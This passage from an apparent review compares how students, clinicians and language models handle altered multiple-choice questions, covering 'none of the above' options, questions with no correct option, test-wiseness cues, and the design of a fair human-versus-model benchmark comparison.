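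GPT-4o selected the MMLU questions that would still make sense with NOTA as the correct answer. Its choices matched human labels for 72.4% of a sample of 200. The paper reports a kappa of 0.82 for the same comparison. This must be an error, because kappa cannot be higher than the share of agreement.

Further training made one model more likely to choose NOTA, including when it was wrong. After Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on examples with NOTA, its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when NOTA was the correct answer, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when NOTA was a wrong option.

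People can be too willing as well. Klapproth (2025), in *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, randomly assigned 128 students to three versions of a 30-question quiz on politics and history:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No NOTA option | 75% |
| NOTA in every question, the key in 20 of 30 | 49% |
| NOTA in every question, the key in 10 of 30 | 44% |

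Another table in the paper lists all three scores as about six points lower, but the differences between them are about the same. In the last version, more than half of the students' wrong answers were NOTA. The 28 models, by contrast, lost only about six points when NOTA replaced a distractor. This suggests that some students chose NOTA too often, while many models choose it too rarely.

The students took the quiz unsupervised on their own devices. Other experiments have produced conflicting results on using "none of the above" (NOTA) as a distractor. In *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, Little (2023) replaced one wrong option with NOTA in four experiments, and Klapproth cites the paper as finding no effect on difficulty.

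### Questions with no correct option at all

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) tested people and models on sums that offered two wrong answers and no "none of the above" option. A careful test-taker would point out the problem or give the correct answer. The 50 human volunteers answered 30 questions, three of which had no correct option. They averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the ordinary questions and caught an average of 2.02 of the three faulty ones.

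The second average does not fit the other results. The paper reports that 14 people caught none of the faulty questions and 15 missed only one. Even if the remaining 21 had caught all three, the average would be only 1.86.

GPT-4o caught none of the faulty sums in the standard version of the test, although it got every ordinary sum right. The instructions may explain much of this, because the prompt told models to respond solely with A or B, while people could write anything in a text box. In one of the tests, dropping that instruction raised the share of faulty questions caught from 9% to 84%.

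Góral and colleagues also gave models 200 MedMCQA questions with no correct option. They left medical questions out of the human quiz because these would have favoured some volunteers, so the study has no human score on them.

### The order and number of options

There is less human evidence about option order. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018) gave medical students ten questions with the options either in a logical or numerical order or out of order. They scored 48.7% with the options in order and 47.2% with them out of order, which is not a significant difference. Reordering also barely changed the MedQA scores of the models Afrasyab tested in July 2026. With only ten questions, the human test could have missed a small effect, and it did not measure whether students favour particular letters.

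The number of options also matters little to doctors in training. *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items* (2023) found three-option questions 2 points easier than four-option ones in one specialist exam and equally hard in another. GPT-5.2 Chat gained 1 point on MedQA when Guo and colleagues cut the options from four to three.

### Test-wiseness

Test-wiseness is the skill of using flaws in a question to find the correct answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. One example is picking the longest option.

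Pham and colleagues measured how much such flaws help. In October 2017, 263 medical students at the University of Adelaide took a mock exam in one of two versions. Questions that had a flaw in one version had none in the other. Six of the ten flaws bear on the tests given to models:

| Flaw | Score with the flaw | Score without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disease or sign named after a person gives a clue | 71.3% | 63.0% | +8.3 |
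| Implausible distractors | 51.5% | 47.0% | +4.5 |
| The longest option is correct | 66.2% | 61.9% | +4.4 |
| Options out of logical order | 47.2% | 48.7% | −1.5 |
| "None" or "all of the above" among the options | 49.4% | 51.8% | −2.3 |
| Two options form a pair | 50.4% | 54.0% | −3.6 |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant, and only the first would still be significant after correcting for ten tests. The researchers also divided the students by surname rather than at random. Still, the results suggest that people use some of the same cues as models. The length cue made a difference of 4.4 points for these students, while models lost 6.6 points when Wang and colleagues removed it from image questions.

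People and models may therefore both be using shortcuts even when their scores fall by similar amounts. People may learn shortcuts through practice. Sam and colleagues, quoted by Mee and colleagues, argue that students who work through many past papers can get good at picking the right option without understanding the topic in depth.

### People's part in the AI studies

The AI studies have involved people in very different ways:

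| Study | Change | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Options removed | Answered both forms and lost 22.29 points, compared with 39.43 for the models |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | Options removed | No human group; a veterinarian reviewed some of the grading |
| Griot and colleagues | Invented organ | Two physicians answered a sample of the questions |
| Bedi and colleagues | NOTA as the key | A clinician checked the altered questions |
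| Tam and colleagues | NOTA as the key | Student scores came from an earlier experiment |
| Gu and colleagues | Images withheld or swapped | Clinicians rated the questions; no doctors' scores on the altered ones |
| Asadi and colleagues | Images withheld | Radiologists' scores on the X-ray questions served as a comparison |
| Hong and colleagues | Misleading remarks | Two doctoral students checked 100 questions |
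| Xu and colleagues | Edited cases | Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions |

Singh and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because people answered the same medical questions in their original and altered forms. In several of the other studies, experts checked the questions instead of taking the test. A check can show that an altered question still has one right answer, but a doctor who agrees with that answer might not have chosen it in an exam.

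Without human scores on the altered questions, it is hard to say whether a model is above or below human level. On MedQA with the options, human experts score 87% and Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models averaged 88.0%. Without the options, the models averaged 59.3%, but that isn't comparable to the experts' 87%, which was scored with them. If the experts also lost 15 points, like the students in the licensing-question experiment, they would score 72%, well ahead of the models. If they lost 29, about as many as the models did, they would score 58% and the two would be about level.

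### A fair comparison

A fair test would give clinicians and models the same altered questions. Clinicians not taking the test would first check that every altered question still had one defensible answer. Each participating clinician would then answer a random half of the questions in their original form and the rest in their altered form. The models would answer both forms several times, in separate conversations.

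Clinicians and models would need the same instructions and the same freedom to object to a question. Graders of written answers should not know whether a person or a model wrote them. For NOTA questions, Pachai suggests offering a bonus to students who can also write in the missing answer. Asking both groups to do so would show who chose NOTA for the right reason.

Suppose such a test gave these results:

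| | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| Clinicians | 85% | 75% | 10 |

The clinicians' fall estimates how much harder the change made the questions for a competent reader. Subtracting it leaves the part specific to the models:

15 − 10 = 5 points

Without the clinicians for comparison, researchers might have attributed all 15 points to a shortcut. Even the remaining 5 could have another cause, such as a reluctance to choose "none of the above".

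The test would need many answers to detect a difference of 5 points. With 1,000 clinician answers to each form, the 95% margin of error on the drop in the clinicians' score would be about 3.5 points. With 100 answers to each, it would be about 11 points, too wide to tell whether the models had lost more than the clinicians. These margins are calculated as if every answer were independent, but each clinician answers many questions, so the true margins would probably be wider.

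The clinicians should also start from a score close to the models'. If the clinicians' score had fallen from 60% to 50%, the models' score would still have fallen 5 points more, but both groups would have lost one-sixth of their correct answers. It would then be unclear whether the change had hurt the models more.
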